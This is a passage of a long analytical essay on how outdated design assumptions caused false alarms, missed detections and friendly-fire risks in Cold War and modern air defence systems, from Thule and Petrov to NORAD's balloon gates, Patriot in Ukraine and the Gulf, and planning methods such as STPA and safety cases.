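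A spending limit also contributed to the Moon alarm. The original plan gave Thule separate tracking radars, which would have followed individual objects and reduced false alarms, but the Air Force opened the site without any to stay under the limit. Workers started building the first tracking radar in the same month as the alarm and finished it in July 1961. Meanwhile, engineers changed the system to keep echoes from the Moon out of the computer.

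### Satellites, drills and a faulty chip

After the Moon, electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment at the site caused false reports. Engineers stopped these by fitting the vehicles with suppression kits, and staff used the equipment only in screened rooms. The false alarms that followed did come from an outdated assumption, that little except a missile would cross both fans. The Air Force wrote its requirement a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. By 1961, less than four years later, there were enough satellites and fragments in orbit to cause false alarms in both fans at Thule and at the second site, in Alaska. Engineers installed a filter for these objects that July.

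Such filters need updating as the objects in orbit change. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to the president's national security adviser, to say that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his later recollection that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A coastal radar had mistaken an incoming space object for a missile, according to a related Archive page. It is unclear whether the radar lacked a suitable filter or the object got past one.

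Other famous alarms had nothing to do with what was in the sky. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed hundreds of Soviet missiles because its systems had treated a missile drill as a real attack, as UPI (2019) reports. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused another false warning. Better assumptions about the operating environment would not have prevented either alarm, since the first came from a failure to keep test data apart from live data and the second from a broken part.

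### Reflected sunlight and Petrov's decision

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. The designers knew that sunlight reflected from clouds can look similar on an infrared sensor, so they put the satellites in elongated orbits from which the sensors viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth. A rising missile would then appear against the darkness of space instead of bright clouds.

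Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko's computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived.

The usual explanation is that the Sun, the satellite and high clouds over the United States lined up so that sunlight reflected straight into the sensor. If so, the designers were wrong to assume that the viewing angle would keep such reflections out. Oko had entered service only the year before, so this assumption was not old. It had been wrong from the start, but only for a rare alignment that testing might easily have missed.

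Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Most of the evidence for his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he also said he had not been certain.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that an attack and a false alarm seemed equally likely before anybody counted the missiles, that one real first strike in 100 would begin with so few, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The count would then reduce the probability of an attack from 50% to about 2%. But this reasoning assumes that the enemy would rarely begin with a small strike. If American planners had switched to a small opening strike, Petrov's rule would have been outdated, just as assumptions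 in software can be.

The radars could provide better evidence because reflected sunlight cannot produce a radar echo. Wainstein and colleagues saw a similar advantage in the infrared satellites that the United States began using in 1971, which could confirm or contradict its radars. But a radar on Soviet territory cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection meant little when the first alarm sounded.

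Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. Still, they would have had only minutes to do so, and he gave them a reason to wait. (How far other systems can rely on a supervisor like him is a separate question.)

### A research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large, multi-stage rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines armed with Trident missiles could operate. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

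There was only one rocket, which might have reassured Petrov but would not necessarily have reassured the Russians. Military planners on both sides had long worried that an attack might open with a single high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable radars and communications before the main strike.

The warning system treated a rocket of that size, rising from that area, as a probable missile. This had been sensible for decades, because the rockets scientists had launched from Andøya since the 1960s were smaller and flew lower. The 1995 rocket, a Black Brant XII, climbed to over 1,400 km. A new civilian activity had made an old assumption wrong, much as satellites had at Thule.

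There was also a simpler, administrative failure. Norway had notified Russia of the planned launch weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. If it had, they could have recognised the rocket without any change to the software. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, but the failure to pass on the message is much less disputed.

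### Balloons below the speed limit

In 2023, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) discovered that nobody notices an object that the software has discarded, whereas a false alarm gets attention.

On 28 January, NORAD's radars in Alaska detected a Chinese surveillance balloon, according to testimony cited by the Heritage Foundation (2024). It drifted across Alaska, Canada and the continental United States until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The old radar settings did not hide this balloon. The Washington Times (2023) reported that it was about 200 feet tall and that General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, said his staff had tracked it before it reached American or Canadian airspace.

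VanHerck disclosed that NORAD had not detected four earlier balloons when they approached or crossed the United States, according to a summary by Erickson (2023), *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*. American intelligence agencies had detected them instead. VanHerck called this "a domain awareness gap" in remarks quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

He explained part of the gap on 12 February, in a briefing published as the Pentagon's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). A radar can measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from it by the change in the echo's frequency. NORAD's radars used "velocity gates" to discard returns that were too slow. These worked like Patriot's range gate at Dhahran, but filtered returns by speed instead of location. By the time of the briefing, NORAD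 had adjusted some gates so that operators could see slower and smaller objects.

Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, VanHerck's Canadian deputy, told a parliamentary committee in Ottawa that NORAD's old sensor settings were meant to detect long-range bombers and, later, cruise missiles, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Both fly at hundreds of miles an hour, so a filter that removed slow objects had little downside and spared the operators a great deal of clutter. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, said in PBS NewsHour's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm the operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect.

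Unlike the failure to account for the Moon, this filtering was deliberate and had suited its original purpose. It became outdated when China started sending balloons, although spy balloons were not new. The United States had sent camera balloons over the Soviet Union in 1956, two years before the United States and Canada formally established NORAD.

The velocity gates may not explain all four missed balloons. A balloon's size and altitude also affect whether radar detects it, and its thin envelope may reflect little of the signal. VanHerck said that analysts had reconstructed earlier balloon flights, but the public statements do not identify which setting or sensor failed in each case.

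### Why NORAD had not changed the gates earlier

VanHerck announced the change to the gates just 15 days after NORAD detected the Chinese balloon. By contrast, the new long-range radars he wanted were scheduled to take more than a decade, which he told senators in March was too long (Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023)). Since the gates were so much easier to change, why NORAD did not adjust them earlier needs some explanation.

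At the February briefing, a *Financial Times* reporter pointed out that the administration had told Congress about the balloon programme the previous August. VanHerck answered that NORAD had seen no need to change the gates until the latest balloon showed how slowly such objects moved. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, added that intelligence analysts had understood the earlier flights mostly in retrospect. She also said this balloon was "categorically different" because it had crossed the whole continental United States.

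Dalton's answer explains why officials became more worried in February, but not why they needed a longer flight to recognise that NORAD's radars could filter out balloons. The intelligence agencies already knew that balloons had reached North America, and NORAD knew that its radars discarded slow objects, but nobody had put the two facts together. The Patriot Project Office had made a similar mistake in 1991, when it received proof that the range gate drifted but did not ask how long other crews were running their batteries.

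### Three more objects in three days

On 9 February a ground radar detected an object near Alaska, and a fighter shot it down off the northern coast the next day. Another fighter shot down an object over Canada's Yukon territory on 11 February, and a third object fell into Lake Huron on 12 February.

The last of these shows how little information operators can have when they look for slow, small objects. On the afternoon of 11 February, NORAD picked up a radar contact about 70 miles north of the American border. F-15 fighters reached the area shortly before dark and found nothing. The ground radar then lost the contact, and civilian aviation authorities had never tracked it, so NORAD called it an "anomaly". Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, approaching Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed this.

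By the next afternoon the object was at about 20,000 feet over Lake Huron, where it could have endangered airliners. According to *1st missile strike at aerial object over Lake Huron missed, Milley says* (Copp, 2023), an F-16 fired a heat-seeking missile that missed and fell into the water. A second missile hit the object.

The timing suggests that NORAD found the objects because it had changed the gates, and Pelletier said this was "probably" the reason. Dalton said more cautiously that closer scrutiny and better radar settings might "at least partly" explain the increase. VanHerck also said operators were on heightened alert. People who have just tracked a spy balloon for a week will look harder at a faint return, whatever the filter settings. To separate the two effects, NORAD could run recordings from before January through the new settings and count the slow objects. VanHerck said his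 staff would examine the old data, but NORAD has not published a count.

Officials knew very little about what they had shot down. VanHerck said the objects were very small, returned weak radar echoes and moved at roughly the speed of the wind, but he refused to call them balloons. Pilots flying past at hundreds of miles an hour could not describe them reliably. On 16 February President Joe Biden said they were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers. Nearly three years later, Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025), in a Canadian policy paper, still described the one over the Yukon as a "suspected balloon" and the other two as objects.

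If Biden's account is right, the wider gates worked as intended and the three objects were harmless. A speed filter determines only whether operators see an object. Operators could now see more objects, but NORAD had not gained any new way to identify them. Shooting down all three was a separate decision, which officials justified mainly by the danger to civilian aircraft. VanHerck judged that none posed a military threat.

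Pelletier expected the new settings to produce more false contacts, such as birds or wind-blown dust. Even under the old settings, NORAD had sometimes sent fighters after radar tracks that turned out to be birds or weather. It has time to check some of these tracks with fighters because a balloon takes days to cross the continent. An attack drone can be as small as a balloon and nearly as slow, but the people it is heading for may have only minutes to respond.

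## How have air defences designed in the Cold War coped with drones and newer missiles?

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that carries explosives and crashes into its target. Russia has used it against Ukraine since 2022, and Iran sent drones of this family against American forces in the Gulf in the war that began on 28 February 2026. A Shahed is smaller and usually much slower than the aircraft and ballistic missiles that Patriot faced earlier, and cheap enough to launch by the hundred. Russia has also changed how its ballistic missiles fly.

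### Small echoes and costly interceptors

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the range at which a radar can detect an object grows only with the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects:

detection range ∝ (reflecting strength of the object)^(1/4)

If a drone reflects a hundredth as much radar energy as a fighter (an illustrative ratio), the same radar will detect it at about 32% of the distance. If it also flies at a fifth of the fighter's speed, again for illustration, it will take about 1.6 times as long as the fighter to reach the radar after being detected. This calculation assumes a clear view, but hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can hide a low-flying drone, and the ground produces its own echoes. Software that discards slow objects, as NORAD's did until 2023, may discard drones as well as birds.

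Even if the crew can see a drone, it may not be worth a Patriot interceptor. Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of attack drones, according to an Army report described in an ABC News story carried by the radio station KJLH. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to the Associated Press article *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (Newsday, 2026). Firing one at each of 2,000 drones would use up more than three years of production at that rate.

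Ukraine's crews therefore keep PAC-3 interceptors for ballistic missiles and leave low-flying drones and many cruise missiles to shorter-range systems, according to an analysis summarised in Gândul's *Rachetele Patriot, ultima linie a apărării în Ucraina*. The results against drones have been fairly good. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that tracks the air war, put the interception rate at 87% in September 2025 and 80% in October, when 1,077 drones got through, compared with just under 100 in February. That implies more than 5,000 launches in October, with about 35 drones a day getting through.

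US Navy ships faced similar weapons in the Red Sea. The Navy has spent money on correcting Aegis since the *Gettysburg* shootdown, but it is unclear how much of it, if any, went towards adapting the software to Houthi drones, or how long such changes took.

### Patriot against missiles that change course

The first Patriots reached Ukraine in April 2023. The following month, a Patriot unit shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile that entered service more than thirty years after Patriot did. In January 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force credited that unit's brigade with shooting down more than 140 ballistic missiles. This is the Air Force's own count, but Ukraine's constant requests for more interceptors strongly suggest that they work.

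This success is little evidence of how well an unmodified Cold War design copes. The PAC-3 interceptor, which destroys a missile by colliding with it, came from upgrades made in the 1990s, so Ukraine is using a system whose owners had already revised its main assumption about the threat.

In 2025 Russia's Iskander-M (a ground-launched ballistic missile) and Kinzhal began to manoeuvre late in flight instead of following a predictable path, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). Patriot's predicted intercept point becomes less reliable if the target can turn. An interceptor that must collide with its target also has less room for error than one that explodes nearby.

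Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reports that Patriot uses algorithms to tune its performance to a particular weapon. If so, some of that tuning will be wrong for a modified missile until engineers record its new behaviour and send out an update.

### What the interception figures measure

Several organisations have published interception rates, mostly based on the Ukrainian Air Force's reports. *Iskander*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, contains a dataset for the period up to October 2025. *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, in The Straits Times, gives Bloomberg's analysis for 2026. Later figures come from Axe's *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (2026) and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

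| Period | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 October 2025 | 24% (227 of 939) | RUSI |
| Summer 2025 | 40 to 50% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| August 2025 | 37% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| September 2025 | 6% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Autumn 2025 | Under 20% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| Night of 5–6 July 2026 | 0 of 29 | The Straits Times |
| October 2026 | 7% | Axe |
| September to November 2026 | 8% (26 of about 331) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

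These rates are not fully comparable because some include only Iskanders and Kinzhals, while others add fast cruise missiles such as the Zircon. The total of 331 launches is an outside research group's estimate, as the Air Force did not publish a total.

The monthly samples can also be very small. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted 108 ballistic missiles in October 2025, 240% more than in September, which puts the September total at about 32. A rate of 6% would then mean two interceptions. If each missile independently had the same 37% chance of being intercepted as in August, the odds of stopping two or fewer would be below one in 10,000, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. But the missiles are not independent, because they arrive in groups, and a group aimed at a city without a Patriot will all get through. RUSI's data show uneven results. Ukraine intercepted no Iskanders or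 Kinzhals in 273 of 345 attacks, and stopped all or most of them in only 18.

It helps to break the rate into parts:

interception rate = share aimed at defended places × share of those that the crews fire at × share of those that they hit

The overall interception rate is not enough to tell whether a Patriot's software is outdated or its crews are short of interceptors. Suppose half the incoming missiles are heading for places defended by a Patriot, the crews fire at 80% of these, and they hit 90% of the ones they fire at. The overall rate is 36%. If new manoeuvres cut the hit rate from 90% to 20%, the overall rate falls to 8%. If the hit rate stays at 90% but a shortage of interceptors means the crews can fire at only 20%, the overall rate falls to 9%.

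### Outdated software or empty launchers?

There is reasonable evidence of a mismatch in September 2025. Officials described a change in the missiles' flight, and the interception rate fell even though Russia launched fewer missiles, so it is less likely that the number of missiles overwhelmed the crews. Ali reports in *The Independent* that a former Ukrainian official called the change a "game-changer for Russia". According to the same *Financial Times* report, American deliveries of interceptors had slowed, which may also have contributed to the fall.

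By 2026 the shortage of interceptors had become a better explanation for why missiles got through than Russia's modifications to them. Before July, Ukraine had been stopping roughly a third of the ballistic missiles in large attacks, which would have been unlikely if the modifications had made Patriot useless. That rate would be higher than the national one, because large attacks usually include well-defended cities such as Kyiv. Bloomberg found that the rate improved around the times President Volodymyr Zelensky announced new deliveries. The Iran war then used up large numbers of interceptors, and the Associated Press estimated that the American stock had fallen by at least 65%, though the Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal.

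Zelensky said in autumn 2026 that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. At that rate, it would have received 36 from September to November, when its crews made 26 interceptions. Even if they had fired 100 interceptors, nearly three times that supply, about one in four would have hit. So the 8% interception rate mostly reflects missiles that nobody fired at. Software updates could not make up the shortage of interceptors. Axe reports that Russia can launch up to 190 ballistic missiles a month. Firing two interceptors at each would take 380 a month, while Lockheed's entire output in 2025 averaged about 50 a month.

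The published accounts do not show how quickly engineers revised Patriot's software for the modified missiles, although they give dates for the clock correction of 1991. The timing cannot be inferred from interception rates either, because they could recover after a software update, a delivery of interceptors or a change in Russia's targets.

### The F-16 that crashed in August 2024

Ukraine received its first American-made F-16 fighters in early August 2024. On 26 August, one crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. He had been shooting down missiles in an area that Patriot and other ground batteries were also defending.

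Six months later, a possible mismatch emerged between Ukraine's Patriots and its F-16s. Dariia Kaleniuk, a Ukrainian campaigner, told Jillian Kay Melchior for an opinion column in *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised in Ukrainska Pravda (Oliynyk, 2025), that the Patriots had come without a connection to the Link 16 data link. Kaleniuk said nobody expected Ukraine to get F-16s, and when its allies approved them a few months later, "that was not fixed". Melchior's sources thought this might have caused a Patriot crew to shoot down the F-16.

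If Kaleniuk is right, the people who prepared the batteries made an assumption that was reasonable for a few months, and their successors had about a year to correct it before the first F-16 arrived. But she is the only named source for this account, and the Pentagon would not comment on how it configures weapons for its partners.

It is even less certain that a Patriot hit the F-16. A Ukrainian member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, made that claim within days, citing unnamed sources. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, rejected it, and Zelensky then removed him from his post, according to *Ukraine has lost its first F-16 with the cause remaining unconfirmed* (European Security & Defence, 2024). The defence minister said the removal had nothing to do with the crash. *F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine unlikely shot down by 'friendly fire'* (Hodunova, 2024) reports that two senior American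 military officers told *The New York Times* that a Patriot was unlikely to be responsible, while *The Telegraph* said early findings pointed to one.

Another theory is that Mes flew through the debris of a missile that had just been destroyed. In Breaking Defense's *Ukraine's lost F-16* (2024), an industry executive says Ukraine had already lost four fighters this way. The article also reports that neither Ukraine's fighters nor its ground batteries were using IFF in these battles, because both sides flew some of the same aircraft types early in the war, which had caused confusion.

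That last detail weakens the case for blaming the lack of Link 16 alone. Without IFF or a data link, a crew would have needed another way to recognise a friendly jet, such as a call from a controller who knew the flight plan. Reconnecting Link 16 would have helped, but Ukraine's forces had also chosen to fight without IFF. The missing link deserved attention whatever brought down the F-16, but the cause of the crash is too uncertain to count it as a case of an outdated assumption killing a pilot.

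### The drone that nobody detected at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. The Associated Press obtained the Army's investigation in December, and The Straits Times published the agency's account as *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

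An alarm sent the soldiers to their bunkers at 7 a.m. A loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9.38, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. About 20 minutes later, a drone came through the roof. The Army found that no radar "or other defensive measures" had detected it, and no alarm sounded.

Investigators identified the Iranian drone that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait as a jet-powered Shahed (The Times of Israel, *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*). Military briefers told the soldiers' families that it used "new, advanced technology" and was "undetectable" at the time (News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses*, 2026). The technology was not entirely new, since Russia had used similar drones in Ukraine.

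The Army fully redacted more than 50 pages of its nearly 400-page report on the failure to detect an Iranian drone. The reasons for the failure are in a separate classified document, according to Fakti.bg's *US Air Defenses Failed to Detect Iranian Drone*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*. Perhaps the radars received no usable echo, software discarded the echo as clutter, or no suitable radar was covering that area. If software discarded the echo, the failure would resemble the balloon problem of 2023, but no public evidence shows that old settings were the cause.

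There is much better evidence about a different assumption, that Iran was unlikely to attack a commercial port. Commanders made it when they moved the command post there from Camp Arifjan, a large Army base, to spread out troops whom Iran might attack. Dispersal is a sensible precaution against missiles aimed at known bases, but it also moved the soldiers away from the base's defences. The only American air defence that covered the port was a Patriot battery near Camp Arifjan, more than ten miles away and poorly suited to shooting down drones, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*.

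Soldiers testified that they had asked for a counter-drone system and learned that the port was "not a priority". The night before the attack, they watched small drones hover over the port and had no way to stop them. One officer familiar with the intelligence briefings said the site had been rated high-risk, which contradicts the Army's account.

The Army nevertheless concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect its soldiers and that all its sites in Kuwait had layered defences. According to Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait*, the investigators found several counter-drone systems at the port. One soldier swore that there was "no air defence that I was aware of". Both statements could be true if the Army counted equipment the soldier did not know about, or systems elsewhere that covered the port. But the inquiry's general conclusion deserves less weight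 than the testimony it collected, because the sworn statements are specific and the inquiry was meant to establish facts rather than look for wrongdoing.

The Army had made a similar judgement about Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers in January 2024. An early military assessment found that the drone had probably gone undetected because it flew low, and that the base had electronic jammers but nothing that could shoot a drone down. A defence official explained to *The Washington Post*, in a story carried by *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, that 99% of attacks by Iran's allies had been on sites in Iraq and Syria. That record was a poor guide because the attackers could choose their targets, and giving a site less protection because it seemed safe made it more attractive to them.

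### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March, the morning after the Port Shuaiba attack, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean a ground battery such as Patriot.

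A ground battery now looks less likely to have shot down the three US F-15Es. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September the US Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

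If a pilot fired, we can learn very little about automated defence systems from the incident, and the main questions are about training, IFF and the rules for identifying a target before shooting. It is still unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

### An explosion over Bahrain

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 9 March, an explosion in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra, damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people. That day, US Central Command said an Iranian drone had hit a residential area, and nobody mentioned a Patriot missile.

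*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair of the Middlebury Institute in California, gives a different account based on videos and satellite images. It traces the damage to a Patriot battery about 7 km away. A video filmed near the battery shows an interceptor flying low across the sky, then a flash 1.3 seconds after it disappears behind a building. The site had held Patriots since at least 2009, whereas Bahrain received its own only in 2024, so the researchers concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that Americans operated the battery. They believe the interceptor's own explosion did most of the damage.

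According to a Reuters report in Military Times, the news agency showed the analysis to three outside specialists, who found no reason to dispute it. Bahrain then acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot had been involved. Its spokesperson said the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives, and that the damage did not come from either the interceptor or the drone hitting the ground. Bahrain did not say whose battery had fired the missile.

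In both accounts, a Patriot interceptor exploded in the air over people's homes. They differ mainly on whether a drone was there. The researchers accept that the crew may have been aiming at a low-flying drone, and say that this would have been "an irresponsible intercept attempt" over a residential area. They consider a collision with a drone less likely because of the damage pattern and because they found no drone wreckage. Finding no wreckage is only moderate evidence, because they relied on images that residents and officials chose to publish.

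Nobody has shown that a setting or a line of code caused the battery to make an error. If Bahrain's version is correct, Patriot hit its target. The interceptor was probably a PAC-2, an older type with an explosive warhead meant for aircraft and cruise missiles, and its designers had to accept that fragments would fall to the ground. Those fragments matter more when the target is a small drone just above the rooftops than when it is a bomber high above a battlefield. A crew has to weigh the damage the drone might do against the damage the interceptor will do. In Mahazza, the interception could only have prevented damage if there was a drone, and neither government has published any evidence of one.

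## How can outdated assumptions be found before a system is deployed?

Before an armed force sends an air defence system somewhere new, it can look for outdated assumptions by studying the design and the plans, or by testing the system in conditions like those of the deployment. Analysis costs little and can cover situations that would be unsafe to stage, but it finds only the problems that analysts think of. Testing can reveal problems that nobody expected, but only if the tests include the relevant conditions.

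### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners had been working from the future that seemed most likely, but suddenly no single future seemed very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan.

Planners first list those assumptions, finding some in documents and others by interviewing people and watching how they work. An assumption is important if, were it false, the organisation would have to change its plans significantly. (Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions "load-bearing".) The planners then decide how many years ahead to look, and search for events in that period that could make each assumption false. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible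 event would make it false, even if the planners don't predict that event.

For each assumption that is both important and vulnerable, the planners choose a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the risk of failure has changed. They also look for shaping actions, which are mostly meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and planning for that world.

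The Army could have done this for Patriot in August 1990. One assumption was that a battery would run for only a few hours before moving. An order to defend an airfield would make that assumption false, because airfields don't move. Any log showing a battery running for more than eight hours would have been a good signpost. As a shaping action, the Army could have ordered regular restarts. As a hedge, it could have left one battery running for a week in the United States and checked whether it still tracked targets accurately.

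However, the planners might well have discarded this assumption as unimportant. They could recognise its importance only if they knew what depended on it, and there is no sign that anyone in 1990 knew that tracking accuracy depended on running time. Before crossing any assumption off the list, the planners would have needed to ask the software engineers what would happen if it were false.

There is little evidence on how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nobody can prove a planning method's value in the short term, so they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Several parts of the Army used it, but that doesn't show they had fewer surprises.

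### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands that people and software give within a system. It builds on Leveson's theory that accidents can happen even when every component works, because the components can interact unsafely. The *STPA Handbook* explains the method in detail.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a friendly pilot, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.

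Finally, they ask why a competent controller, whether a person or a program, might do that. Often the controller's process model, its picture of the thing it controls, is wrong.

The table applies this to the order to make a Patriot launcher ready, which preceded the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. The battery is assumed to be in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, as Hawley describes.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example | Wrong belief that could explain it |
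|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A real missile arrives while the launchers are on standby | The track is a false echo |
| Somebody gives it | The software has selected a friendly aircraft and fires | "Ready" only prepares for an engagement |
| It comes too early | The battery fires before anyone has checked the target's speed | There will be time to check afterwards |
| It stays in force too long | The battery fires at a jet returning after the attack | Somebody has put the launcher back on standby |

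The second row is close to what Hawley thinks happened. Analysts could have written it without knowing about the false missile track, if they knew that the batteries combined automatic mode with standby launchers. But commanders introduced that combination during the war, so a prewar analysis would probably have missed it. Somebody would have had to repeat the analysis for the new procedure, but doing that for a single order is quick.

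### What McCarthy found in the Tornado case

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, examines the Tornado shootdown of March 2003. McCarthy used CAST rather than STPA. CAST is a related method for finding the same kinds of control failure and wrong belief after an accident.

He found wrong beliefs at most levels of command. The Patriot crew thought Mode 4 replies would be enough to identify friendly aircraft. The Tornado's air wing relied on a check before take-off and expected the equipment to warn the pilots of any later fault. The headquarters above both the air and land forces also believed ground checks were enough.

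McCarthy points out that a successful ground check can miss a mistake in the codes. If the people who load an aircraft's codes test it against those same codes, they learn that the equipment works but not whether other units have the same codes. He recommends checking the codes against an independent source and challenging each aircraft again during flight.

The RAF Board left unclear how hard it would have been to narrow the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. According to McCarthy, the crew could have typed in narrower criteria by hand, and battalion headquarters could have sent the instructions over the radio relay. If he is right, correcting a setting that contributed to two deaths would have needed no new software, but he gives no source for the claim.

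The thesis explains how the errors combined but adds little new evidence about them, because most of its facts come from the RAF Board and the Defense Science Board. It is also weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the accident, because McCarthy already knew which beliefs had turned out to be wrong. A fairer test would give analysts only documents from before the war, then count how many of the later problems they found and how many false leads they produced.

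### Leading indicators

Leveson (2015) combines RAND's ideas with her own in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. In her method, engineers record the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and monitor each important one through a leading indicator, a warning sign that the assumption is weakening or has failed.

Leveson uses signposts for changes that engineers can foresee. For example, they might decide during design to review the classification criteria if a new runway is built nearby. For unexpected changes, she proposes assumption checking, in which the people running the system regularly ask whether its assumptions still hold. One of her examples is an air traffic control system whose airspace becomes more crowded than its designers had considered.

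NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, but Leveson says none of them helped to predict the loss. She wants engineers to trace every indicator to a particular assumption and attach an action to it. Somebody must also make sure the action happens. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, an audit found many of the safety defects two years before the 1984 gas leak, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

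Leveson would decide which assumptions to monitor by asking only whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She would not use estimated probabilities, because engineers' estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing expected a certain battery problem on its 787 airliner once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the expected rate.

Nearly any assumption could fail, so a list of them all would be too long to use. Leveson would leave out implausible failures, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, though she accepts that plausibility partly stands in for likelihood. Her rule helps decide what stays on the list, but an air defence unit would still have to decide what to check daily and what to check yearly. The harm a failure would cause seems a better guide to that than an uncertain estimate of its probability.

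### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. British defence projects commonly require one. The main claim might be that a battery is acceptably unlikely to shoot down friendly aircraft on a given deployment. Narrower claims, each with its own test results, would support it. One might be that the software labels airliners correctly.

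This structure helps when a system moves to a new site, because reviewers can check whether each piece of evidence came from similar conditions. If the evidence for how the software handles airliners comes from a desert range with no airliners, that part of the argument has no support.

The people who write a safety case usually want their system approved, so they may be tempted to collect only favourable evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that those preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was already safe because the type had flown for decades. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to look for evidence against it.

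### Trials with real crews and aircraft

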